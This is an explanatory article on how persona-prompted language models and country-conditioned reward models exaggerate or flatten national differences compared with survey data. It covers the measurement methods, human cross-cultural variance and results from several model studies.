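# National and demographic stereotypes in persona-prompted language models and country-conditioned reward models

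## How models are given a nationality or persona, and how their answers are compared with people's

A persona-prompted language model is a large language model instructed to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a nationality, an age or a religion. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists use such models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and AI researchers use them to study which views a model associates with which people. The answers often resemble stereotypes in that they differ more between groups, and less within each group, than real people's answers do. Reward models, which score a language model's responses by predicting what people will prefer, raise a similar concern when they predict the preferences of people from a single country.

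The basic comparison puts the same survey question to a model and to people. In the World Values Survey, respondents answer "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, put this question 100 times to Bielik-11B, an open-weight model from the Polish consortium SpeakLeash, using a prompt that described an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Of the real American men in the survey who fit that description, 37% chose 10 and the others were spread over the rest of the scale. About 90 of the model's 100 answers were a 5. The model's answers lack the disagreement found among American men, though they don't fit the stereotype of the devout American.

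The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and, by Czolgowski and Iyasele's count, reached 93,728 people in 64 countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that each country must draw a probability sample of at least 1,200 adults. The paper combined 353 of the survey's questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and released them as GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers of each country's respondents. The General Social Survey covers only the United States and goes back to 1972. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used ten attitude questions from that survey's recent waves, on topics such as the death penalty, gun permits and confidence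 in banks.

### Telling the model whom to answer for

The simplest way to give a model a nationality is to name a country in the prompt, but the wording changes what the model is being asked to do. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three wordings. "I am from India" gives the user's nationality without saying whether the model should use it. "Answer as if you are from India" asks the model to role-play. "How do you think someone from India would answer?" asks it to predict another person's answer. The three wordings produced measurably different answers, so two studies that both name a country in the prompt may have run different experiments.

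Some prompt wordings also bias the result. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes many variants. One tells the model that it represents a typical respondent from the country, which comes close to asking for the most common answer. Another tells it not to answer as a global average person would, which comes close to asking for answers that differ from the average. If the first produces uniform answers or the second produces extreme ones, the cause may be the wording rather than anything the model has learned about the country.

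A demographic profile adds further traits. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes silicon sampling, in which the experimenter writes a combination of attributes into the prompt (such as female and in her thirties), has the model fill in a whole questionnaire as that person, and repeats this with many combinations to build a synthetic population. The longer template in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) sets an interview in Singapore in 2020 and gives the respondent's age, sex, citizenship, marital status, number of children, home language, education, religion and ethnicity.

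The language of a prompt is a less specific cue than a named country. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, asked native speakers to check the translations, and did not name a country. Speakers of one language may also come from several countries. Wedgwood and colleagues compare a model's answers in Spanish with those of everyone the survey interviewed in Spanish, including both Argentines and Mexicans.

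A model can also be given a persona through training, without changing the prompt. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five profiles on which Bielik-11B did worst, all of them American, and wrote 1,180 training examples from those groups' answers to non-religious questions. They then fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computation needed by freezing the existing weights and training small added matrices. The target in each example was the group's most common answer, so the training data contained no information about how many people in the group disagreed with it.

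### Reading off the model's opinion

The simplest way to compare a model's answers with people's is to have the model choose one answer. Wedgwood and colleagues collected a single response for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, and measured its distance from the full distribution of human answers. Because a single answer has no spread, even the best possible one will be some distance from the human distribution on any question that divides people. The useful measure in this design is therefore how much the distance changes when the prompt changes.

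Sampling a model repeatedly can show how much its answers vary. Czolgowski and Iyasele ran each profile 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, where temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, so the same prompt returns nearly the same answer every time, and any lack of variety is due to the experimenter's choice of setting. Answers to a single prompt run 100 times vary only through this randomness, whereas running 100 different profiles once each adds variation from the profiles themselves.

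Researchers who have access to a model's internal probabilities do not need to sample its answers. Durmus and colleagues ended their prompt with an opening bracket, so that the natural next token was the letter of an answer option, and recorded the probability of each letter. They caution that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure behind most chat assistants, tend to concentrate probability on fewer options than models that have only been pre-trained.

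A researcher can also ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. One of Chen and colleagues' two prompt formats does this by requiring a probability for every answer option. Reporting a group's opinions is a different skill from answering as one of its members. In a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize, models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when answering one respondent at a time.

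### Measuring the difference

All but the single-answer reading end in a *response distribution*, the share of a population, real or simulated, that picks each answer to a question. For people in country $c$ and answer option $o$ it is

$$P_c(o) = \frac{n_{o,c}}{n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of respondents who answered and $n_{o,c}$ the number who chose $o$. Some studies weight respondents so that the sample matches the national population. The human side is an estimate too, and for narrow groups a rough one. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's data the 95% confidence interval on the distance between model and people was about 0.30 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, for profiles with some ten real respondents, and under 0.05 for profiles with more than three hundred.

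The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two response distributions $P$ and $R$ are. It compares each of them with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+R)$:

$$D_{JS}(P,R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o P(o)\log_2\frac{P(o)}{M(o)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o R(o)\log_2\frac{R(o)}{M(o)}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues report one minus the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence, so their figures can't be compared directly with figures from papers that use the divergence itself (a divergence of 0.09 is a distance of 0.30).

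The divergence ignores the order of the options, so on a ten-point scale it treats a shift from 10 to 9 the same as a shift from 10 to 1. For ordered scales, many researchers therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, usually divided by the length of the scale. For Bielik-11B and the American men, the distance was 0.365, or about 3.3 of a possible 9 steps.

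Both measures compare one pair of distributions at a time. The *variance share*, written $\eta^2$ (eta squared), looks at all the groups together and gives the fraction of the total variation in answers that lies between them:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_g \sum_i (y_{gi} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_{gi}$ is the answer of person $i$ in group $g$ as a number, $n_g$ the size of the group, $\bar{y}_g$ its average and $\bar{y}$ the average over everyone. The variance share is 0 when all groups have the same average answer and 1 when a person's group fully determines their answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the question about God because it sharply separates China (average 2.8) from Slovakia (6.4) and the United States (6.7). Even for this question, the variance share is only roughly a quarter, calculated from the countries' averages and approximate standard deviations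 with the three countries weighted equally, so about three quarters of the variation is among people in the same country.

Chen and colleagues subtract the human variance share from the model's and call the result a stereotyping index. For questions whose options have no natural order, they also use Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't require coding the answers as numbers.

### Two countries and a yes/no question

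Suppose that 60% of people in country A answer yes and 40% answer no, and that the shares are reversed in country B, which is equally large. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and each country's average is 0.1 away from it, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each country is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Country therefore explains 0.01 of the total variance of 0.25, or 4%.

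If a model answers 90/10 for A and 10/90 for B, each country lies 0.4 from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.16. The variance within each country falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and country explains 64% of the total variance. The model still gets the majority right in both countries, and its pooled answers split 50/50, as the people's do, so checking majorities or the pooled total would not reveal any error.

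| Yes/no answers | Country A | Country B | Variance share of country | Variance within each country | Divergence from the people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60/40 | 40/60 | 4% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Strong exaggeration | 90/10 | 10/90 | 64% | 0.09 | 0.091 |
| Mild exaggeration | 70/30 | 30/70 | 16% | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| No difference | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.007 |

The last two rows show that distance from the human answers is not enough to judge a model. A model that quadruples the share of variance explained by country gets almost the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as one that removes the difference between the countries.

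*Exaggeration* means that the model's answers differ more between groups than people's answers do, and *attenuation* means that they differ less. *Homogenization* means that the model's answers vary less within a group than those of its real members. *Caricature* here means exaggeration and homogenization together, as in the 90/10 model. Homogenization can also occur with attenuation. For example, Gemma3-12B, another model that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested, answered the question about God with a 7 for nearly every profile from every country.

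On a yes/no question, it is hard to distinguish exaggerated differences between countries from reduced variety within them, because a country whose answers move towards a 90/10 split both moves away from its neighbour and loses internal variety. On longer scales, one can occur without the other, so the share of variance explained by country can mislead. Suppose people in two countries average 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 3 in each country. Country then explains 2.7% of the variance. If a model reproduces both averages but has a standard deviation of 1 in each country, that share rises to 20%, although the gap between the averages is unchanged. A high share is therefore evidence of caricature only if the gap has grown too.

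The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural flattening as reduced divergence between countries (attenuation) and caricature as increased divergence, both regardless of variation within each country. It uses "variance flattening" for the loss of diversity within groups (homogenization). Chen and colleagues mean attenuation when they argue that models do not flatten groups. So one author can report that models flatten nationalities and another that they do the reverse, and both can be right about the same data. Below, "flattening" appears only where an author uses it, with its meaning stated.

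None of these measures assesses how each respondent's answers fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that a generator can match the human distribution on every question and still produce combinations of answers that no human gave. Drawing each answer independently from the national shares would do this because it would pair devout answers on one question with secular answers on the next at the rate expected by chance.

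### Reward models

A reward model influences which answers a language model learns to give. It is usually itself a language model, altered to take a prompt and a response and return a single number. Developers train it on records of people choosing between responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected such choices from participants in five countries. They saw four responses to each prompt, three of which the researchers had curated to differ along a dimension of values, such as traditional versus progressive gender roles. Choices varied widely within each country, so a country's preferences form a distribution, just as its survey answers do.

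The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It sets the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses to the second at

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Each score $r(x,y)$ depends on both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log P$ over all recorded pairs. Only differences between scores matter; adding 5 to every response changes nothing.

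A reward model's scores reflect its raters' preferences. The human feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied came mainly from North Americans and was mainly in English. A *country-conditioned reward model* either takes the country $c$ as an additional input, $r(x,y,c)$, or learns only from the choices of raters from one country.

If people in the two-country example prefer the response that states their own view, a well-fitted reward model for country A scores the yes response $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the no response, and the one for country B scores it lower by the same amount. For a population that actually split 90/10, the difference would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The scores therefore preserve the size of the majority if the data contain the minority's choices in the right proportion.

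Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, which researchers call the *policy*, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most set-ups subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

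$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Best-of-N* leaves the weights alone: the model draws $N$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.41 and a lead of 2.20 lead it to the same choice.

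## How much people differ between and within countries

Whether a model exaggerates national differences depends on how large those differences are among people. They are small on the survey questions behind the best-known measure of national culture. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede based that measure on surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, and reported that country of residence accounted for 4.2% of the variance in individual answers. Gerhart and Fang re-analysed his data in 2005 and put the figure at 1% to 7%.

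Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, cite both figures and find a larger one themselves. They combined 558 studies from 32 countries and regions that used Hofstede's questionnaire or a closely related one. The questionnaire measures individualism, acceptance of unequal power ("power distance"), preference for competition over care ("masculinity") and unease about unpredictable situations ("uncertainty avoidance"). Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance in these values.

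The gap between 4% and roughly 20% probably has much to do with what counts as one observation. In the meta-analysis, each observation is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging cancels most of the differences among individuals, so country explains a larger share of the remaining variance. A persona-prompted model usually answers as one person at a time, so the 4% figure, which is for individual answers, is the fairer comparison. If country explained 20% of the variance in a model's answers to one of Hofstede's questions, that would be similar to the meta-analysis figure but about five times the share for individual people.

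Some other traits explained more of the difference between samples than country did. Taras and colleagues sorted the samples into seven occupational groups, from workers to top managers, and these accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Age and sex explained almost nothing, though the test of sex was weak because the data recorded only the percentage of men in each sample and many samples were mixed. A persona prompt that gives nationality, age and sex but no occupation may therefore leave out the trait that matters most for some values.

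### Distances between pairs of countries

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured how far apart countries are two at a time. They took the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries from two waves of the World Values Survey (2005 to 2014) and borrowed a statistic from population genetics, the fixation index:

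$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}.$$

Here $H_T$ is how often two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and $H_g$ is how often two people from the same country do. In the earlier example of countries that split 60/40 and 40/60, $H_T$ is 0.50 and $H_g$ is 0.48, so the index is 0.04, the same as the variance share. The cultural distance between two countries is this index averaged over all questions.

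The United States is 0.026 from Canada, 0.115 from Japan, 0.150 from China and 0.234 from Egypt, the most distant country from it in the data. No country is as far as 0.3 from either the United States or China. The true variance shares could be half as large as these figures, because the paper also gives a formula for categorical answers that divides by the number of countries minus one, which doubles the result for a pair.

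Regions within a country also differ from each other. The average distance between regions is 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. On average, two regions of India differ more from each other than India as a whole differs from the United States (0.093). A model told only to answer as someone from India therefore has considerable regional variation to reproduce.

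Some countries' populations are also more varied than others. Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on Hofstede's individualism scale (38 and 37), but Brazilians' beliefs and values vary more than Turks' do. Across about 40 countries, Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people's answers tend to be more uniform the further a country is culturally from the United States (a correlation of −0.81 between distance and a general index of variation). So if a model gives less varied answers for a distant country than for the United States, some of that uniformity may be accurate. Measuring how much requires comparing the model's answers with those of the country's own respondents.

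### Which topics divide countries

People in different countries agree most about which broad values matter. *Whence differences in value priorities* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared three data sets with different questionnaires: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries (84,887). It found more consensus than disagreement in all three. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Conformity was the only kind of value whose pattern of answers made it a good candidate for part of a country's shared culture.

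People in different countries also rank their values in a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found widespread agreement on this order among representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Across more than 56 countries, people ranked loyalty and helpfulness near the top and wealth and authority near the bottom. Personality also varies little between countries. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, measured 30 traits in 130,602 people from 22 countries and found support for their hypothesis that national differences would be small.

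Religion and sexual morality are the topics most likely to divide countries sharply. The World Values Survey's question about God is one example, though a hand-picked one. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map, which places countries on two axes, also relies partly on answers about God, abortion and homosexuality. But the map uses national averages, which leave out disagreement within countries, so it can't be used to rank topics by how much of the variation in answers lies between countries.

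### Errors that widen or narrow the differences

Some errors make countries look more different than they are. If a phrase sounds stronger in one language than in another, everyone who reads the stronger version shifts their answers in the same direction, and the shift counts as a national difference. A national habit of choosing the ends of a scale has the same effect. To guard against that habit, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important" and did the same on the negative side. But merging answers also hides differences of degree. If two countries both lean liberal but one leans further, much of the difference disappears. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether response style could explain their results and ruled it out.

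Careless or misread answers have the opposite effect, because they add random variation within every country and so reduce the share of variance that lies between countries. Suppose country explains 4% of the variance in answers to a question, and half of the remaining 96% is this kind of noise. Without the noise, country would explain 4/52, or 7.7%.

The choice of respondents also matters. Hofstede surveyed employees of one company, who resembled each other in ways that other people in their countries did not. Kajonius and Mac Giolla ran their survey online and in English, which may have drawn people with more in common than the populations they came from.

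### What people believe about national character

People describe larger personality differences between nations than personality tests show. For *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005), Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. They compared these ratings with 11,479 personality descriptions of individuals by people who knew them, from 47 cultures, and with 25,732 self-reports from 30 cultures.

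The raters placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In the descriptions of real individuals, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points. The comparison is rough because the 10-point unit for national character came from the spread of the raters' judgments, not the spread of personality among individuals. Correlations do not depend on these units, and the median correlation between a culture's believed and measured scores across all the traits was only 0.04. The English had the poorest match, with a correlation of −0.57 between their believed profile and the one measured from descriptions by others.

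So national stereotypes, at least about personality, do not seem to be just exaggerations of real differences. Gender stereotypes match measured differences better. People in many countries think of women as warmer and men as more assertive, and Terracciano and colleagues note that personality tests find small differences in the same direction. Raters also disagreed about their own nation. The median correlation between two raters was only 0.17, and it took an average of about 81 raters' judgments to produce a stable national stereotype.

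Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) argued that the personality tests might understate differences between countries, because people tend to judge themselves and their friends against their compatriots. A punctual person in a punctual country may seem ordinary there. Heine and colleagues compared several measures of conscientiousness with outside indicators, such as the accuracy of public clocks and walking speed. Beliefs about national character correlated strongly with these indicators, while self-reports and descriptions by others did not. If they are right, Terracciano and colleagues underestimated the differences between cultures and were too quick to call the beliefs unfounded. However, clocks and walking speed also reflect wealth and city life, so the indicators don't establish whether the beliefs are accurate either.

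Closely related populations offer a better test, because their members are more likely to judge people by similar standards. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a later review, describes two such cases. Canadians' picture of the typical Canadian is nearly the opposite of Americans' picture of the typical American, but when people in both countries rated a compatriot they knew well, the average profiles were the same. Both Italians and foreigners believe that southern Italians are warm and easy-going and northerners cold and organized, but direct ratings of individuals don't distinguish the two groups.

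The Canadian and American stereotypes may come from how people write. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (2018) links the stereotypes to the language of tweets from the two countries. Because language models learn from text, a model could absorb a national stereotype from real differences in wording between two populations whose personalities are alike.

### A model of how stereotypes exaggerate

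The economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a formal account of exaggeration in *Stereotypes* (2016). They start from the psychological idea of representativeness. A trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. Such traits come to mind easily, so people overestimate how common they are. One version of the model gives the believed share of trait $t$ in group $G$ as

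$$\pi^{st}_{t,G} = \frac{\pi_{t,G}\left(\pi_{t,G}/\pi_{t,-G}\right)^{\theta}}{\sum_s \pi_{s,G}\left(\pi_{s,G}/\pi_{s,-G}\right)^{\theta}},$$

where $\pi_{t,G}$ is the true share in the group, $\pi_{t,-G}$ the true share in the comparison group, and $\theta$ the strength of the distortion. At $\theta = 0$ beliefs are accurate. The denominator, which sums over all the possible traits $s$, makes the believed shares add up to 1.

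Suppose countries A and B split 60/40 and 40/60, with $\theta = 1$. For A, yes gets a weight of 0.6 × (0.6/0.4) = 0.90 and no gets 0.4 × (0.4/0.6) = 0.27. The believed split is therefore 77/23 for A and, by symmetry, 23/77 for B. An observer with these beliefs would attribute 29% of the variance to country, when the true share is 4%. With $\theta$ at about 2.2, the believed split for A reaches 90/10.

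In that example the distinctive answer is also the majority answer, but the formula can turn a minority into a believed majority. If 10% of people in one country have a trait and 1% in the comparison country do, the believed share at $\theta = 1$ is 55%. If 20% in the comparison country have it instead, the believed share falls to about 5%. Always choosing the most common answer would produce a different error, implying that nobody in the country has the trait. A language model that favours distinctive answers and one that favours common answers will both show too little variety on many questions, so low variety alone doesn't show which tendency a model has.

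The model can explain how people exaggerate a small real difference, as with gender, but not why they see opposite personalities in Canadians and Americans, whose measured profiles match. When two groups have identical distributions, every ratio in the formula is 1, so the model predicts accurate beliefs. To explain the stereotype, the groups would have to differ in something else people observe, such as language, which people then mistake for a difference in personality.

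### Using surveys to judge a model

No single figure for how much people differ by country can be used to judge every model. Country explains about 4% of the variance on Hofstede's questions and roughly 25% on the question about God in three contrasting countries, so a share of 15% in a model's answers would be too high for the first and too low for the second. The model's answers need to be compared with those of individual people from the same countries to the same questions.

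Even then, a survey records the noise in people's answers along with their opinions. In the earlier calculation, a model that reproduced everyone's real opinions and made no careless errors would show a variance share of 7.7%, against a human figure of 4%. It would appear to exaggerate national differences and to lack variety within countries, even though it wasn't stereotyping anyone. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. Until they do, a modest excess over the human variance share is weak evidence of caricature.

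Surveys of belief record the stereotype itself, so unlike surveys of opinion, they can also help show where a model's exaggeration comes from. If a model told to answer as Swiss people gives answers closer to the students' ratings of the typical Swiss than to what Swiss respondents report about themselves, it has probably learned what people believe about the Swiss.

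## Survey tests of models told to answer for a country

Naming a country in a prompt usually brings a model's average answers closer to those of people in that country, but the answers often move much too far or not far enough. Naming Jordan moved the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, almost all the way from its defaults to those of people in Jordan. Its default answers were already close to Finland's, and naming Finland moved them more than ten times as far as was needed to match.

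### The first large test

In 2023 Durmus and colleagues tested a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic, on the GlobalOpinionQA questions. They asked each question in three ways: as the survey worded it, with a request to say how someone from a named country would answer, and in translation. They named six countries, including China, Russia and Turkey. Each country's score was the average similarity between its answers and the model's across all the questions.

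With no country named, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming China or Russia made its answers most similar to those of Chinese or Russian respondents. When asked in Russian, though, it still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Naming a country and asking in its language could produce opposite answers to the same question. When asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose to let the government ban calls for violent protest, as 57% of Turkish respondents did. When asked the question in Turkish, it answered that people should be free to make such calls.

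On some questions, naming the country made the answers worse. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer. Asked how a Russian would respond, the model raised the probability to 73.9%. Its explanation cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues read this as over-generalization. They suggest that the model may have seen too little text about some countries to learn more than superficial associations.

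The most common answer among Russians was "morally acceptable", at 42.1%, but the model gave it 0.5%. The model picked a minority view that fits Russia's conservative image, even though Americans chose that view just as often. Its confidence alone would not show stereotyping, because a model asked to predict one Russian's answer can reasonably choose the most common one.

Another question was whether most people are better off in a free market economy. The model's default answer was "mostly agree", and most Turkish respondents agreed too. When asked to answer for someone from Turkey, the model switched to "mostly disagree" and explained that many Turks were ambivalent about capitalism and inequality.

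Durmus and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such errors were. They are compatible with the rise in overall similarity, because an average over many questions can improve while some answers get worse.

### Moving too little, too far or the wrong way

The answers about Russia and Turkey went wrong in different ways. For a question with a numerical answer, let $d$ be the model's default answer, $p$ its answer with the country named, and $h$ the average answer of people in that country. The ratio

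$$k = \frac{p - d}{h - d}$$

compares the move the model made with the move it needed to make. At $k = 1$ the model matches the country exactly. Between 0 and 1 it moves in the right direction but stops short, and above 1 it overshoots. A negative value means that it moved the wrong way. For the share of Russians who find sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, $k$ is (73.9 − 0.8)/(31 − 0.8), or about 2.4.

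Many studies report only whether the model's answers ended up closer to the country's. The remaining distance is $|k-1|$ times the original distance, so the answers end up closer whenever $k$ is between 0 and 2. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that covers half the distance ($k=0.5$) from one that overshoots by half the distance ($k=1.5$). The first has kept some of its default bias, while the second may be exaggerating what is distinctive about the country.

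Overshooting also differs from exaggeration, which means making the gap between countries too large. Suppose the model's default answer on a ten-point scale is 2, and people in countries A and B average 6 and 7. If the model answers 5 for A and 7 for B, it overshoots neither country but doubles the gap between them. If it answers 8 for A and 9 for B, it overshoots both but gets the gap right. Researchers who test one country at a time can detect exaggeration only if they also compare results across countries.

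### Country prompts across 107 countries

The best-known evidence in favour of naming a country comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), whose *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They tested five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and concern for the environment. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

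The researchers first told each model that it was an average human being, and then that it was one born and living in a particular country. They did this for 107 countries and territories, used ten wordings for every model except GPT-3, and averaged the results. Each set of answers gives a point on the map, and the error is the straight-line distance from that point to the country's own point.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries where naming the country helped |
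|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country cut the average error by 35% to 39% in the three newer models, and by 12% and 16% in the older two. In the newer models, the error stayed the same or grew for 19% to 29% of countries. GPT-3's answers moved closer to those of four countries in five, but not by much, so the share of countries that improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

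These results depend heavily on the models' default positions. All five models started near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and far from countries such as Jordan, Libya and Ghana. GPT-4o started 4.10 units from Jordan, so any move straight towards Jordan of up to 8.2 units would have counted as an improvement. It started only 0.20 units from Finland, so even a move straight towards Finland would have counted as a failure if it was longer than 0.4 units. A model that captures only roughly how countries differ could therefore improve on most of the world and still do badly on the countries it resembles by default.

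GPT-4o's information about Jordan was more than roughly right, since its answers ended up only 0.36 away. But with Finland named, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so its answers moved at least 2.23 units. The distance also rose by about two units for Andorra, Switzerland and Luxembourg, which had all started within 0.6. The distances don't show whether the answers moved further towards secular and self-expression values, exaggerating what makes these countries distinctive, or back towards the world average, making them look more ordinary than they are.

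The model started farther from Taiwan, and the distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94. Overshooting Taiwan by that much in a straight line would have required a move of more than six units, so the model more likely moved in the wrong direction.

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found similar gains in open-weight models. Many of the large improvements were for African-Islamic, Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries, and the paper suggests they often came from moving the model away from its Western default. Results for some countries were still poor, even after software optimized the prompts.

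The tone of the questions also affects a model's position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models the same ten questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, without naming a country. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. By comparison, naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average error by 0.85.

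Tao and colleagues used ten prompt wordings that varied phrases such as "average human being" and "typical person". All ten were neutral in tone, so averaging over them would not remove an effect of tone. The comparison between prompts with and without a country is more reliable than the models' positions, because both kinds of prompt had the same tone. Even so, a model's exact distance from any one country deserves little weight.

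### Matching individual Egyptians and Americans

AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave models the harder task of reproducing particular people's answers. They selected 303 Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then gave a model these traits and the person's region, and asked it to answer 30 of the survey's questions as that person. The researchers left out any question that both members of a pair had answered the same way, so the test focused on differences between the two.

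The four models were GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat, the multilingual mT0-XXL and AceGPT-Chat. AceGPT-Chat is a version of Llama-2-Chat with further training in Arabic and English. Averaged over the models and over prompts in English and Arabic, their answers exactly matched the American's 33.8% of the time and the Egyptian's 27.0% of the time. With partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, the scores were 59.1 and 47.2 out of 100. No model could come close to 100% on exact matches, because people who share all six traits still disagree.

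GPT-3.5 did much better for Americans than for Egyptians, with 39.3% exact matches against 26.0%. AceGPT-Chat, the model with extra Arabic training, had slightly more exact matches for Egyptians (29.7% against 27.7%), but it also did better for Americans when near misses counted. Across all the models, the match was worse for groups underrepresented online and for questions about social values.

In contrast to Durmus and colleagues' result, asking in Arabic instead of English raised GPT-3.5's score for Egyptians from 47.1 to 50.2 with partial credit, and AceGPT-Chat's from 46.1 to 49.5. It lowered Llama-2-Chat's by about three points, probably because that model had learned mostly from English text. The results may differ because Durmus and colleagues used language in place of a named country, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues added it to a description that already placed the person in, say,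 Cairo. Arabic may help a model answer as an Egyptian when the prompt already describes one.

### Chinese and American personas

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people, as they should if Western defaults came only from the companies that build the models. They used ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They gave each model an American persona, a Chinese persona or none, asked the questions in English and Chinese, and averaged 20 answers to each.

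One set of questions came from the World Values Survey and asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. The other set was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, in which people rate how well 36 statements describe them. It covers six kinds of moral concern: care for others, equality, proportionality (rewards in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination).

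The researchers put every person's and every model's ratings on a common scale and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of ratings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. All 20 models resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones. The difference in similarity was about 0.30 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.175 on the moral questionnaire. For models made in China, the difference was only 0.03 smaller on the survey questions and not detectably smaller on the moral questionnaire.

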